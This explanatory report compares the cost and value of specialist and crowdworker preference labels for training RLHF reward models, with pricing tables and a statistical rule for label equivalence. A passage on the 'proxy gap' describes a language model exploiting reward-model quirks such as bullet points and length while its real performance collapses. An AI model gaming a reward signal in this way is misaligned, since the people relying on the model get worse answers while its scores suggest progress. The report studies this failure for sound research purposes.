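# Cost-effectiveness of specialist versus crowdsourced preference labels

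## Preference labels, who gives them, and what cost-effective means

A preference label is one person's judgment of which of two language model answers is better. AI developers buy tens of thousands of these labels because much of what they want from a model (a clear explanation, a sensible tone, a story worth reading) can't be checked against an answer key. They fit a second model, the reward model, to the labels and use its scores to train the language model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some labelers are anonymous workers on an online platform. Others are engineers or physicians, who can cost ten or more times as much per label. Whether the more expensive labels produce a better model depends on how the developer uses them.

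### From one prompt to a trained model

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives three possible replies to a user who asks what Schrödinger's cat illustrates. The first correctly answers quantum superposition, the condition of being in two states at once until someone looks. The second changes only one word, "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes it wrong because entanglement is a link between particles. The third repeats the mistake and adds a flourish about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics.

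In a comparison, the annotator reads the prompt and two of these answers, then picks one answer. An annotator who has studied physics will probably catch the wrong word, but one who hasn't sees two fluent sentences, one of them longer and apparently more thorough. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference labels are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and that an annotator may reward a confident but false answer.

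Annotators often give a finer verdict than A or B. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), they chose among six grades, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, or declared neither answer valid, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The team bought three to five labels for every comparison (this is redundancy), kept the three that agreed best and averaged them. It discarded comparisons where even those three differed widely, and left ties out of the training. Most developers simplify further. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter on RLHF, notes that even early projects with eight-point scales reduced the result to a binary signal for the reward model. A specialist may know exactly why an answer fails, and how badly, but the usual training method keeps only the choice. The chosen answer may also be wrong, since an annotator shown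 the two wrong answers about the cat can still give a good label by picking the less bad one.

The reward model turns these choices into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for data from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, P is the probability that an annotator picks A, and r(A) is the reward, the number that the reward model assigns to A. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the following loss, averaged over all comparisons, as small as possible:

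Loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

One real reward model gave the three answers about the cat 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66 points, in the order above. By the formula, these scores imply a chance of barely over 50% that an annotator prefers the correct answer to its one-word corruption, and a 45.5% chance that they prefer it to the longer wrong answer. If a physicist labels the first answer better than the third, the loss on that label is 0.79, and training raises the first score and lowers the third. The loss would be only 0.13 if the correct answer led by 2 points. A label from someone who was misled by the longer answer would move the scores the other way. The loss has no term for the annotator's credentials, so a physicist's label counts the same as a guess unless the developer adds a weight.

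In the last step, the language model writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Annotators never see most of these answers. If the labels have taught the reward model to favor longer answers, the language model will learn to write longer answers. Best-of-N selection is a cheaper way to use the same scores. The language model writes N answers, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

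Some tasks need no annotator. A program can check the final number in a mathematics problem or run tests on code, and developers increasingly train directly on such checks. Wang and colleagues say human feedback is needed for the remaining tasks, where nobody can easily verify an answer. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) still call RLHF indispensable for such tasks.

### Between crowdworker and specialist

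Crowdworkers, at one end of the range, are hired from a general pool without any credential in the subject. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited fifty people through the online platform Prolific for an annotation experiment. They had to be fluent in English, own a desktop computer and have an approval rate of at least 95%, criteria that don't measure knowledge of a subject such as physics.

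"Specialist" is a much broader term. Wang and colleagues required a degree in a relevant subject for their science and mathematics comparisons, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for the comparisons in languages other than English. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyses MultiPref, a dataset that pairs ordinary crowdworkers with domain experts who had passed a screening. In medicine or law the requirement may be a licence to practise. These credentials are evidence of different things. A degree shows that someone studied the subject, perhaps long ago, while a screening test can come close to measuring the labelling task itself. Fluency in Spanish is a real qualification for judging Spanish answers, but hundreds of millions of people have it, far more than have a licence in cardiology.

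Many paid annotators fit neither description. In the audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), every annotator held at least a bachelor's degree in a STEM field, though not necessarily the field of the question. *OSReward* (2026) used six computer science graduate students to judge recorded runs of AI agents operating a computer, and three experienced researchers to settle disagreements. The work took roughly 800 hours. Crowdworkers can also qualify through training instead of a degree. For an earlier dataset in the HelpSteer series, annotators had to take a training course and pass trial assignments. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models, so the anonymous crowdworker is no longer the obvious point of comparison.

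A finding about "experts" therefore describes the particular people the study hired. *Whose Gold?* criticizes researchers for normally reporting their choice of whom to hire in an appendix and never returning to it.

### Gain per dollar, and gain in what

Cost-effectiveness in this field means the improvement that a batch of labels brings, divided by what the batch costs. For a developer who already owns some labels, the relevant figure is the gain from the next dollar. If a specialist's label costs ten times as much as a crowdworker's, it has to bring ten times the gain to be equally cost-effective. The break-even price ratio is the expert-to-crowd price ratio at which a dollar buys equally useful information from either pool. The cost of a label also differs from the cost of a finished comparison, which requires three to five labels with the redundancy Wang and colleagues use.

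The numerator causes more trouble than the price. Studies report at least three different gains, often under the same word, "quality".

**Label accuracy** is the share of labels that match a reference verdict. A physics textbook supplies the reference for the cat question. No such source exists for comparing two competent essays, so researchers tend to use the majority view of some group. If that group consists of experts, the expert pool starts with an advantage unrelated to skill.

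**Reward-model accuracy** is the share of comparisons in a held-out test set (one not used in training) for which the reward model scores the better answer higher.

**Quality of the final language model** is what the developer is paying for. After the reinforcement learning, researchers measure it by testing the model on tasks or by having its answers compared with a rival model's. The comparison is made by people or by a model judge, which is a language model that labels comparisons in place of a person. This is the most expensive of the three to measure, because each set of labels needs its own training run.

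### How benchmarks score a reward model

Research on preference data often uses two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Both count how often a reward model scores a correct answer higher than a wrong one. The size of the lead doesn't matter, so 4.48 against 4.47 counts as a full success.

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench from 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. For most of them, the same language model wrote both the correct and the wrong answer, so that a stronger model's style could not reveal which was correct. Every answer has three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three are "easy", with the correct answer in the more elaborate style; three are "normal", with matching styles; and three are "hard", with the wrong answer in the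 more elaborate style. The top reward model of 2024 scored 89.0% on the easy comparisons, 74.7% on the normal ones and 46.6% on the hard ones, where random guessing would score 50%.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has 350 pairs of answers to difficult exam and competition questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A language model answered each question several times, and the researchers kept only questions that it answered sometimes correctly and sometimes not. They labelled the pairs using known solutions and automatic checks. They argue that on hard material, crowdworkers short of time may favour the answer that looks more plausible or is longer. The benchmark tests a model judge on each pair twice, with the order reversed, and marks it wrong if its two verdicts conflict. Random guessing would therefore score 25%. A reward model scores each answer separately,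 so order does not matter and random guessing would score 50%.

Scores on both tests have risen since the early results. Reward models scored between 59% and 64% on JudgeBench in 2024, and Wang and colleagues reached 73.7% there and 82.4% on RM-Bench the following year. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists the language model Kimi-K3, working as a judge, at 93.5% on JudgeBench and 83.6% on RM-Bench. The same table shows that steering the judge's leanings raised its RM-Bench score to 99.7% but lowered its JudgeBench score to 80.5%, so neither score should be read as a measure of general quality.

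These tests also fit the purpose of human labels poorly, because both benchmarks rely mostly on questions with checkable answers, for which developers can often do without annotators. A specialist's better judgment of which treatment plan is more prudent, or which code is easier to maintain, could improve a reward model considerably but barely change scores on these benchmarks.

### Why a gain at one stage can disappear at the next

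Better labels need not make a reward model noticeably more accurate. Wu trained reward models on a public set of about 160,000 comparisons and deliberately reversed some of the labels. Reversing one label in ten lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) suggests that such results occur because random mistakes pull the predicted probabilities toward 0.5 but seldom across it, so the model becomes less confident but its rankings rarely change. A developer who pays specialists to remove those mistakes may see almost no change on a benchmark.

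Which labels are wrong matters as much as how many. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels, all on the pairs with the smallest difference in reward, the signal nearly vanished. Reversing the same number on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. Two sets of labels with identical accuracy can therefore train very different reward models. If crowdworkers' errors cluster on close technical comparisons, as seems likely, their average accuracy will overstate the quality of their labels.

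The link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it is weaker still. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the language model it produces. Lai and colleagues took two reward models that scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on one, 87.9% and 88.5% on another, 65.2% and 65.1% on the third) and trained the same language model with each. In one run the language model kept improving, but in the other its performance collapsed while the reward climbed steadily. These reward models write out their reasoning before the verdict, and the one used in the failed run reached correct verdicts through unsound reasoning far more often. It relied on features, such as the presence of bullet points, that a language model can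 learn to exploit during training. Across all the reward models in the study, benchmark accuracy correlated only 0.22 to 0.38 with the final result, though that rests on a handful of models.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a larger test. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, they used 13 reward models to train four small language models. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 predicted improvement even less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts. They measured improvement by another reward model's score, which is a weakness, but they saw similar trends when a model judge compared the answers instead.

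According to their theory, this happens because ranking accuracy counts every error equally, even though an error about an answer that the language model almost never writes barely affects training. Some errors even help, because scoring a mediocre answer too low can keep the language model from settling on it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also proves that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the language model currently writes, improvement is slow, however accurate the ranking. In the cat example, the correct answer's lead of 0.01 is enough for a perfect score on a benchmark but provides almost no signal for training.

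The choice of benchmark makes some difference. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and later performance, against 0.21 for the older RewardBench, but they had only four reward models and neither correlation was statistically significant. In Wu's best-of-N test, a reward model trained on the original labels judged the selected answers. They improved less as the share of reversed labels grew, and when half the labels were reversed, selection was no better than picking at random. A developer could miss this by relying on the corrupted reward models' own scores, which all rose steadily as N increased.

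## What one comparison costs from a specialist and from a crowdworker

A specialist who earns $90 an hour and spends 10 minutes on a comparison earns $15 for the label. A crowdworker who earns $12 an hour and spends 3 minutes earns $0.60. The specialist's label costs 25 times as much because the specialist earns 7.5 times as much per hour and takes more than three times as long.

Those are wages for one label. The developer wants a comparison it can train on, and that costs more. A vendor usually recruits the annotators and keeps part of what the developer pays. Someone has to check the work. Many projects buy several labels for each comparison and then throw some comparisons away. A rough formula covers all of this:

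Price per usable comparison = k × (w × t / (1 − m) + q) / s

Here w is hourly pay, t is the time per comparison in hours, and m is the fraction of the developer's payment that goes to the vendor. The cost of quality checks per label is q, the redundancy k is the number of labels per comparison, and s is the share of comparisons that survive filtering. Developers seldom publish even two of these six numbers for the same project, so most estimates combine pay from one company's job listing with times from another team's log.

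### Checks, repeats and discards

Quality checks include entry tests, comparisons with known answers mixed in among the real ones, and review by a second person. Part of the cost is fixed per annotator, so it adds more to each comparison when an annotator labels fewer of them. For example, an hour of training would add $4.50 per comparison for a specialist who earns $90 an hour and labels 20 comparisons, but only $0.04 for a crowdworker who earns $12 an hour and labels 300.

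Better instructions also cost money, but can pay for themselves. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text. In pilot rounds, some annotators objected to trivial or ambiguous details, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the team told them to look for major errors and omissions instead, the rate at which all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%. With such an improvement, a project that kept only unanimous verdicts would pay almost a fifth less per kept item, not counting the cost of the pilots.

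Redundancy multiplies everything before it. Yasunaga and colleagues, for example, used three annotators per item.

The share kept is the factor that budgets most easily miss, and only the discards that come after people have done their work belong in it. For the knowledge and mathematics questions in Multimodal RewardBench, a model answered each question ten times. The team dropped the 20% of questions on which all ten answers were right or all were wrong. That step used a known answer key and cost no expert time. Experts then read the answers that had reached the correct result, and the team removed another 40% of the items because the reasoning was flawed. With three experts per item and 60% of items kept, each surviving item took five expert judgments. (These experts judged whether a single answer was sound and did not choose between two, but the arithmetic is the same.)

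A developer can raise the share of comparisons it keeps by choosing easier material. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled a very large preference dataset from public sources and found many pairs too ambiguous to label, such as two answers that asked the user for clarification in slightly different words. They discarded any pair that an annotator couldn't decide and prioritized objective, uncontroversial ones. This saves money but tilts the dataset toward questions that a program or a model could often settle.

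### Advertised pay in late 2026

The most detailed public figures on pay come from a job-listing site that reads vendors' public job boards every hour. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For each kind of work it gives the median rate on each platform, and the platforms differ enormously:

| Work | Lowest platform median, per hour | Highest platform median, per hour |
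|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) |
| English-language roles | $12 (OpenTrain AI) | $160 (Alignerr) |

Location explains some of this, since the platforms hire in different countries, but pay also differs among roles open to US residents. For those roles in law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. The work probably differs too, since "finance" can mean a bookkeeper or a fund manager.

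Across all platforms, median pay for law, medicine and finance together was $80 an hour, with a typical range of $50 to $170, according to AITraining.jobs' listing for an independent consultant. Coding roles had a median of $60 and a typical range of $35 to $140, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026). The median for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was $90. For all kinds of work, the median was $50, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026).

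Pay for generalists is harder to determine. A listing from the vendor AfterQuery, more than a year old, advertised $43 an hour for a general data annotator, while IXO offered $15 to $38 for someone to evaluate chat and search results. The $43 is well above the $24 that Volga Partners advertised for professional fields. Depending on which two listings are compared, a specialist's hour costs from about half as much as a generalist's to 25 times as much ($300 against $12).

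The example at the start therefore pairs a specialist on fairly ordinary pay with a low-paid crowdworker. Ninety dollars an hour is the US median for mathematics and science, and the top of the $80 to $90 range that the vendor Mercor offered a mineral-exploration geophysicist in AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*. Twelve dollars an hour is the lowest platform median for work in English. If the crowdworker earned $43 an hour instead, a three-minute label would cost $2.15, and the ratio of specialist to crowdworker cost per label would fall from 25 to 7.

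Press coverage has focused on the highest-paid work. In October 2026, recruiters advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Scarcity presumably explains part of these rates. The same article reported that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, where Wu recruited crowdworkers, so you can no longer tell from a platform's name whether a project hired specialists or crowdworkers.

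All these are advertised rates, not the wages people took home or the prices AI laboratories paid. A listing may quote a maximum, and each listing counts equally, however many hours of work it leads to. EconoTimes cautioned in *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) that the listings don't show how common specialist assignments are or how steadily contractors can get paid hours. It described a radiologist who earned in one hour roughly what another data contractor earned in a week. AITraining.jobs earns a commission on some of the jobs it links to, although it takes the rates from the vendors' own boards.

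Company-wide averages are a slightly better guide to actual pay, and they are far below $400. Mercor gives its average contracted rate as $90 an hour, while EconoTimes reported an October average of $110 for the company. The two figures may cover different dates or groups of contractors, and neither source explains how its figure was calculated.

### What the vendor adds

Vendors don't publish their prices for expert labels, so the evidence on their margins is indirect. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Mercor pays contractors 60% to 70% of its gross revenue. On that estimate, a specialist who earns $90 an hour costs the developer between $129 and $150 an hour.

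Financial documents allow a partial check. Weinberg and Hornstein reported in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. If contractors received 60 to 70 percent of that, they would have earned $2.0 to $2.4 million a day. This is consistent with the earlier disclosures of more than $2 million a day that Sacra mentions, though the figures may not be independent. About 91% of the revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, so Mercor's overall margin is roughly the one that the leading laboratories pay.

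Scale AI, an older vendor, charges by the task and marks up labor enough to keep a gross margin of at least 50%, according to Sacra's profile of the company. The developer therefore pays at least two dollars for each dollar of wages. If a developer bought crowd labels on Scale's terms, with a 50% margin, and specialist labels on Mercor's, with a 35% margin, the $0.60 crowd label would cost $1.20 and the $15 specialist label would cost $23.08. The ratio would drop from 25 to about 19.

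The share pays for recruitment, interviews and payroll, and often for some review of the work. If a developer's vendor checks labels before delivering them, setting q to zero or close to it avoids counting those checks twice.

The table below completes the example using these numbers. It assumes a 35% vendor share for both pools, three labels per comparison, a second annotator who repeats one label in ten as a check, and a quarter of comparisons discarded. All of these values except the vendor share are illustrative, though fairly close to what the projects above did.

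| Running price | Specialist | Crowdworker |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for one label | $15.00 | $0.60 |
| Plus the vendor's share | $23.08 | $0.92 |
| Plus quality checks | $25.38 | $1.02 |
| Three labels per comparison | $76.15 | $3.05 |
| After discarding one comparison in four | $101.54 | $4.06 |

Both prices have grown almost sevenfold. Ten thousand usable comparisons would cost about $1 million from specialists and $41,000 from crowdworkers. The ratio is still 25 because every step after the first multiplies both prices by the same factor. It changes only when the developer treats the pools differently. For example, if the developer collects one specialist label but five crowd labels per comparison, and changes nothing else, the prices per comparison become $33.85 and $6.77, a ratio of 5. Whether five crowd labels are as informative as one specialist label depends on how often each kind of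 annotator is right.

### Prices that projects have disclosed

Published figures are few, and they measure different things: some are wages, some are prices to a customer, and some are planning assumptions.

| Source | Date | Annotators | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yasunaga and colleagues | February 2025 | Experts in mathematics, 30 college subjects and general topics, hired through Surge AI | $250 an hour |
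| Liu, Zeng and colleagues | July 2025 | Fewer than 20 trained annotators, joined by unpaid authors | $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison, at 10 seconds to 5 minutes each |
| Liu, Zeng and colleagues, budgeting example | July 2025 | Human annotators; language models | $0.50 per human label; $0.05 per model label |
| Mercor | 2026 | Contractors in all fields | $90 an hour on average |
| Contrary Research | Before mid-2023 (history) | A software developer placed by Mercor | $500 a week to the client, of which Mercor kept about 30% |
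| Sacra | Undated | Scale AI's image labelers | $0.02 per image plus $0.06 per annotation |

Only the first three rows directly concern data for reward models. Mercor's $90 figure covers all kinds of tasks, and its early fee dates from when it matched engineers with startups. Scale's prices are for annotating images, which takes much less time than reading two essays.

The $250 an hour from Yasunaga and colleagues is the compensation they offered, so any fee that Surge charged on top would raise the price. They don't say how long a judgment took. If it took ten minutes, one judgment cost $41.67, and the five judgments for each knowledge or mathematics item kept in the finished benchmark cost a little over $208. There are 1,144 of these items, about a fifth of the dataset, so expert pay for them would total nearly $240,000. This price is easier to justify for a benchmark than for a training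 set, because a benchmark needs only a few thousand items and people reuse them for years.

The Skywork figures are far lower and deserve some scrutiny. The longest labels took 30 times as long as the shortest, but the most expensive cost only 7 times as much as the cheapest. If the quickest labels were the cheapest and the slowest were the most expensive, annotators earned $36 an hour on the quickest pairs and $8.40 on the slowest. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels. The total cost can't have been much above $80,000 and may have been a tenth of that. Some of the labor was free because authors also annotated without pay. The annotators could use search engines and language models, and for objective questions a model had often checked each answer in advance. This help reduces the time each label takes without lowering the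 annotator's hourly rate.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also give a budget for copying their method. With $50,000, a developer could buy 100,000 human labels at $0.50 each, or buy 50,000 human labels and spend the other $25,000 on language-model labels and automatic filtering, which costs $0.01 per pair. The second plan exceeds the budget, because the half million model labels they suggest, at $0.05 each, would use all of that $25,000 before any filtering. Still, at these prices a human label costs ten times as much as a model's, even though the human is a trained generalist, not a specialist. They mention "expensive expert annotation services" only to say they assume they aren't paying for them.

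Five minutes of an expert's time at $250 an hour costs $20.83, about 30 times the Skywork project's highest price for a label that also took five minutes.

### Reading time

Annotators spend most of a comparison reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), they needed 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to read a deliberately difficult query and two long answers and say which answer was better. The researchers excluded unusually long times to reduce the effect of breaks, so a developer who pays by the hour would probably pay for more time. A comparison that takes 419 seconds costs $10.48 from a specialist at $90 an hour and $1.40 from a crowdworker at $12 an hour.

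The same researchers also tried a fuller procedure, in which annotators marked the passages they liked or disliked. It took 455 seconds, only 9% longer, because most of the time went into reading closely enough to form an opinion. From each marked comparison the researchers could build 10.4 training pairs on average, one from the verdict and the rest synthetic pairs based on the disliked passages. At $90 an hour, that lowers the cost per pair to $1.09. However, the pairs from one reading all depend on one person's opinion, so they shouldn't count as independent labels. Still, a developer who pays a specialist to read two long answers and records only which one they preferred is wasting much of the value of that reading.

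Longer answers cost more to compare because they take longer to read. An adult reads perhaps 240 words a minute, so a short prompt with two 150-word answers takes about a minute and a half, and one with two 800-word answers takes about seven. The longer time is close to the 419 seconds above, and it allows for only one reading, with no time to look anything up. The same reader gets through 40 words in ten seconds, so the fastest Skywork labels must have come from very short answers, or from pairs that a model had already checked and the annotator only skimmed.

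Longer answers raise both prices but don't by themselves change the ratio between them. If a specialist and a crowdworker read the same two answers at the same speed, the specialist's label costs 7.5 times as much. The ratio rises to 25 only when the specialist spends longer, either because they do more with the same text, such as reworking a derivation that a crowdworker would take on trust, or because developers give specialists longer and harder comparisons. In the second case, the ratio compares prices for two different jobs. A crowdworker who spent ten minutes on the specialist's comparison would earn $2, not $0.60. A price ratio used against the break-even price ratio should therefore be based on the same comparisons and the time each annotator actually takes over them.

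Comparisons take much longer to read when a language model works as an agent. It may run hundreds of commands and edit dozens of files, and the record of a long task can fill tens of thousands of words. Reading two records of 20,000 words each at 240 words a minute takes 2 hours and 47 minutes, which costs $250 at $90 an hour and $33 at $12. One usable comparison from specialists would cost about $1,700, assuming the same vendor's share, checks, repeats and discards as in the table above. At $90 an hour, the roughly 800 hours of annotation for OSReward would cost $72,000 in wages alone.

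A December 2026 listing on AITraining.jobs, *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI*, offered up to $100 an hour for checking whether coding agents had changed software correctly and grading failures such as missed edge cases and weak tests. An annotator on such a job can save time by looking only at the finished change, but a good result can hide bad work. When Yasunaga and colleagues paid experts to read the reasoning behind answers that appeared correct, two in five failed, though labels based only on the final answers would have passed them all. Those were answers to exam and mathematics questions by models from 2024, so the proportion for a current coding agent could be very different.

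## How many cheap labels carry the information of one expert label

When an expert label costs 25 times as much as a crowd label, it is worth buying only if it improves the reward model at least as much as 25 crowd labels would. Under simple assumptions about how people make mistakes, the number of crowd labels equivalent to one expert label depends only on how often each kind of annotator matches the reference verdict. A label from an expert who is right 90% of the time is worth four labels from crowdworkers who are right 70% of the time, or 64 from crowdworkers who are right 55% of the time. This number changes when comparisons are expensive to produce, and the equivalence can fail completely when crowdworkers make the same mistakes.

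### The (2p − 1)² rule

Let s be the probability that the reference verdict favors answer A. By the Bradley-Terry formula, s = σ(d), where d is the difference in reward between the two answers. An annotator with accuracy p reports the verdict correctly with probability p and reverses it otherwise. Their mistakes are random and symmetric: they don't depend on the subject, the length of the answers or which answer is better. The probability that the label favors A is then

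P(label favors A) = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − s) = 1/2 + (2p − 1) × (s − 1/2)

If p is 0.5, the result is always 1/2 and the label carries no information. Any departure from 50% shrinks to 0.8 of its true size with an expert at p = 0.9, and to 0.4 with a crowdworker at p = 0.7. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) uses a formula of the same form for chatbot users who pick one of two answers, but replaces 2p − 1 with a measure of the user's attentiveness.

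Statisticians measure how precisely data determine an unknown quantity by its Fisher information. For a single label, this is the square of the rate at which the label's probability changes with d, divided by the label's variance. In a close comparison s is near 1/2, so the rate is (2p − 1)/4 and the variance is 1/4, which gives

Information per label ≈ (2p − 1)² / 4

The square appears because random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so a signal half as strong takes four times as many labels to detect.

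Labels on different comparisons can add up in this way because they all help to fit the same model. Fitting a reward model that is linear in its features amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The rule is an approximation for real reward models because a large network also learns the features.

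The same expression appears in older work on crowdsourcing. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) proved in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* that the number of labels a task needs is inversely proportional to the crowd's average value of (2p − 1)².

The break-even price ratio is therefore

((2 × expert accuracy − 1) / (2 × crowd accuracy − 1))²

The table applies it to an expert at 0.9, using the $15 and $0.60 labels from the cost example above.

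| Crowd accuracy | Crowd labels worth one expert label | Cost of those crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.8 | $1.07 |
| 0.70 | 4 | $2.40 |
| 0.60 | 16 | $9.60 |
| 0.58 | 25 | $15.00 |
| 0.55 | 64 | $38.40 |

Expert labels are cost-effective only if crowd accuracy is below 58%. If the expert is right 80% of the time instead of 90%, the threshold drops to 56%. How often experts agree with one another and with the crowd therefore matters as much as their price.

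When the crowd's accuracy is close to 50%, small errors in measuring it greatly change the estimate of how many crowd labels equal one expert label. Suppose a developer mixes in 100 comparisons with known answers and the crowd gets 60 right. The plausible range for its accuracy is 50% to 70%, so an expert label could be worth four crowd labels or more, with no upper limit. If the crowd gets 600 right out of 1,000, the range narrows to 57% to 63%, and an expert label could be worth between 9 and 33 crowd labels.

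The rule uses accuracies on close comparisons. On lopsided ones, the expert's advantage grows even if both accuracies stay the same. When the reference verdict favors one answer with 95% probability, one label with 0.9 accuracy carries as much information as about seven with 0.7 accuracy. But the expert's label then carries only about a thirteenth of the information it would on a close comparison, so lopsided comparisons are a poor use of expert time.

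Random mistakes pull the learned probabilities toward 1/2 in proportion to the share of reversed labels. *ROPO* (2024) proves this for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. In a reward model, labels at 0.7 accuracy shrink the better answer's true lead of 2 points to 0.63. That answer still scores higher, so enough cheap labels can recover the ranking.

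### Four non-experts for one expert

The best-known measurement of how many cheap labels match one expert label was made long before RLHF. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to repeat five language tasks that experts had already done, and collected ten labels per item. In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall, as six experts had done. The team averaged the ratings of different numbers of workers to find how many it took to match a single expert's correlation with the other experts.

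On average, it took four crowd workers to match one expert at rating emotions. It took two for anger, disgust and sadness, seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, ten workers still fell short, with a correlation of 0.69 against the expert's 0.71. All 7,000 ratings cost $2, which at four worker ratings per expert rating is equivalent to 875 expert ratings per dollar.

The match with the figure of four in the table is a coincidence, since averaging ratings on a 100-point scale differs from choosing between two answers. Snow and colleagues also picked tasks they expected non-experts to find natural and easy to learn. Most people can tell whether a headline is sad without any training, but they would need training to check a drug dosage. On another of the five tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, majority votes of ten workers reached 89.7% accuracy, while experts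 agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of items.

The team also trained a simple program to predict emotions from the words in a headline. For five of the seven ratings, the program predicted better when trained on labels from one non-expert per headline than on one expert's labels. Snow and colleagues suggest that every individual has biases, experts included, and that a set of crowd labels mixes several people's biases. That mix would be an advantage for a reward model meant to reflect general taste. The evidence is thin, though, because the program learned from only 100 headlines and its predictions correlated weakly with the experts' ratings whichever labels it was trained on.

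### What a comparison costs before anyone labels it

The $15 and $0.60 pay only for judging. Collecting or writing the prompt, generating two answers, and removing duplicates and broken outputs cost the same whoever does the labeling. If this work costs $5 per comparison, the total prices become $20 and $5.60, and their ratio falls from 25 to 3.6. One expert label is worth four crowd labels at 0.7 accuracy, so the expert is now better value. The crowd accuracy needed to break even rises from 0.58 to 0.71.

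This result is sensitive to crowd accuracy and label prices. If the crowd's accuracy is 0.7, expert labels are more cost-effective only when the fixed cost exceeds $4.20. That threshold rises to $7.10 if an expert label costs $25.38 and a crowd label costs $1.02, prices that include the vendor's share and quality checks. At the original prices, the threshold falls to $0.36 if the crowd's accuracy is 0.6.

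Five dollars is far too high for some projects. Liu, Zeng and colleagues took their pairs from public sources, and even the most expensive pair cost only about $0.70, including its label. Five dollars is low when a specialist writes the prompt from scratch, since it buys only three minutes and twenty seconds at $90 an hour. Comparisons between AI agents can cost even more, because someone may have to build a software environment for the agents to work in.

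### One label each, or several on the same comparison

The fixed cost doesn't apply to a second label on the same comparison, so a developer who has already spent $5 on a comparison can add another crowd label for $0.60. The usual way to combine such labels is a majority vote. If 2N + 1 annotators vote independently, each with accuracy p, the vote is correct whenever at most N of them are wrong:

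P(majority correct) = Σ C(2N + 1, i) × p^(2N + 1 − i) × (1 − p)^i, summed over i = 0 to N

Here i is the number of wrong votes, and C(2N + 1, i) is the number of ways to choose which i annotators are wrong. The table below shows the result for a crowd in which each annotator has an accuracy of 0.7. The last two columns apply the (2p − 1)² rule to the majority's accuracy and give the cost of matching the information in one expert label.

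| Crowd votes per comparison | Accuracy of the majority | Cost if comparisons are free | Cost at $5 per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | $2.40 | $22.40 |
| 3 | 0.78 | $3.57 | $13.49 |
| 5 | 0.84 | $4.23 | $11.28 |
| 9 | 0.90 | $5.37 | $10.34 |
| One expert label | 0.90 | $15.00 | $20.00 |

Four crowd labels carry as much information as one expert label if each is on a different comparison. Each is less reliable than the expert's label, but together they train the reward model equally well. Matching the expert on a single comparison takes nine crowdworkers. A developer building a test set needs the right verdict on every item, and therefore needs nine crowdworkers per item.

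If comparisons are free, the cheapest plan is to buy one crowd label for each. If each comparison costs $5 before labeling, collecting nine crowd votes on each costs about half as much as using the expert for the same information. The fixed cost therefore favors the expert only over single crowd labels, as long as the nine voters err independently.

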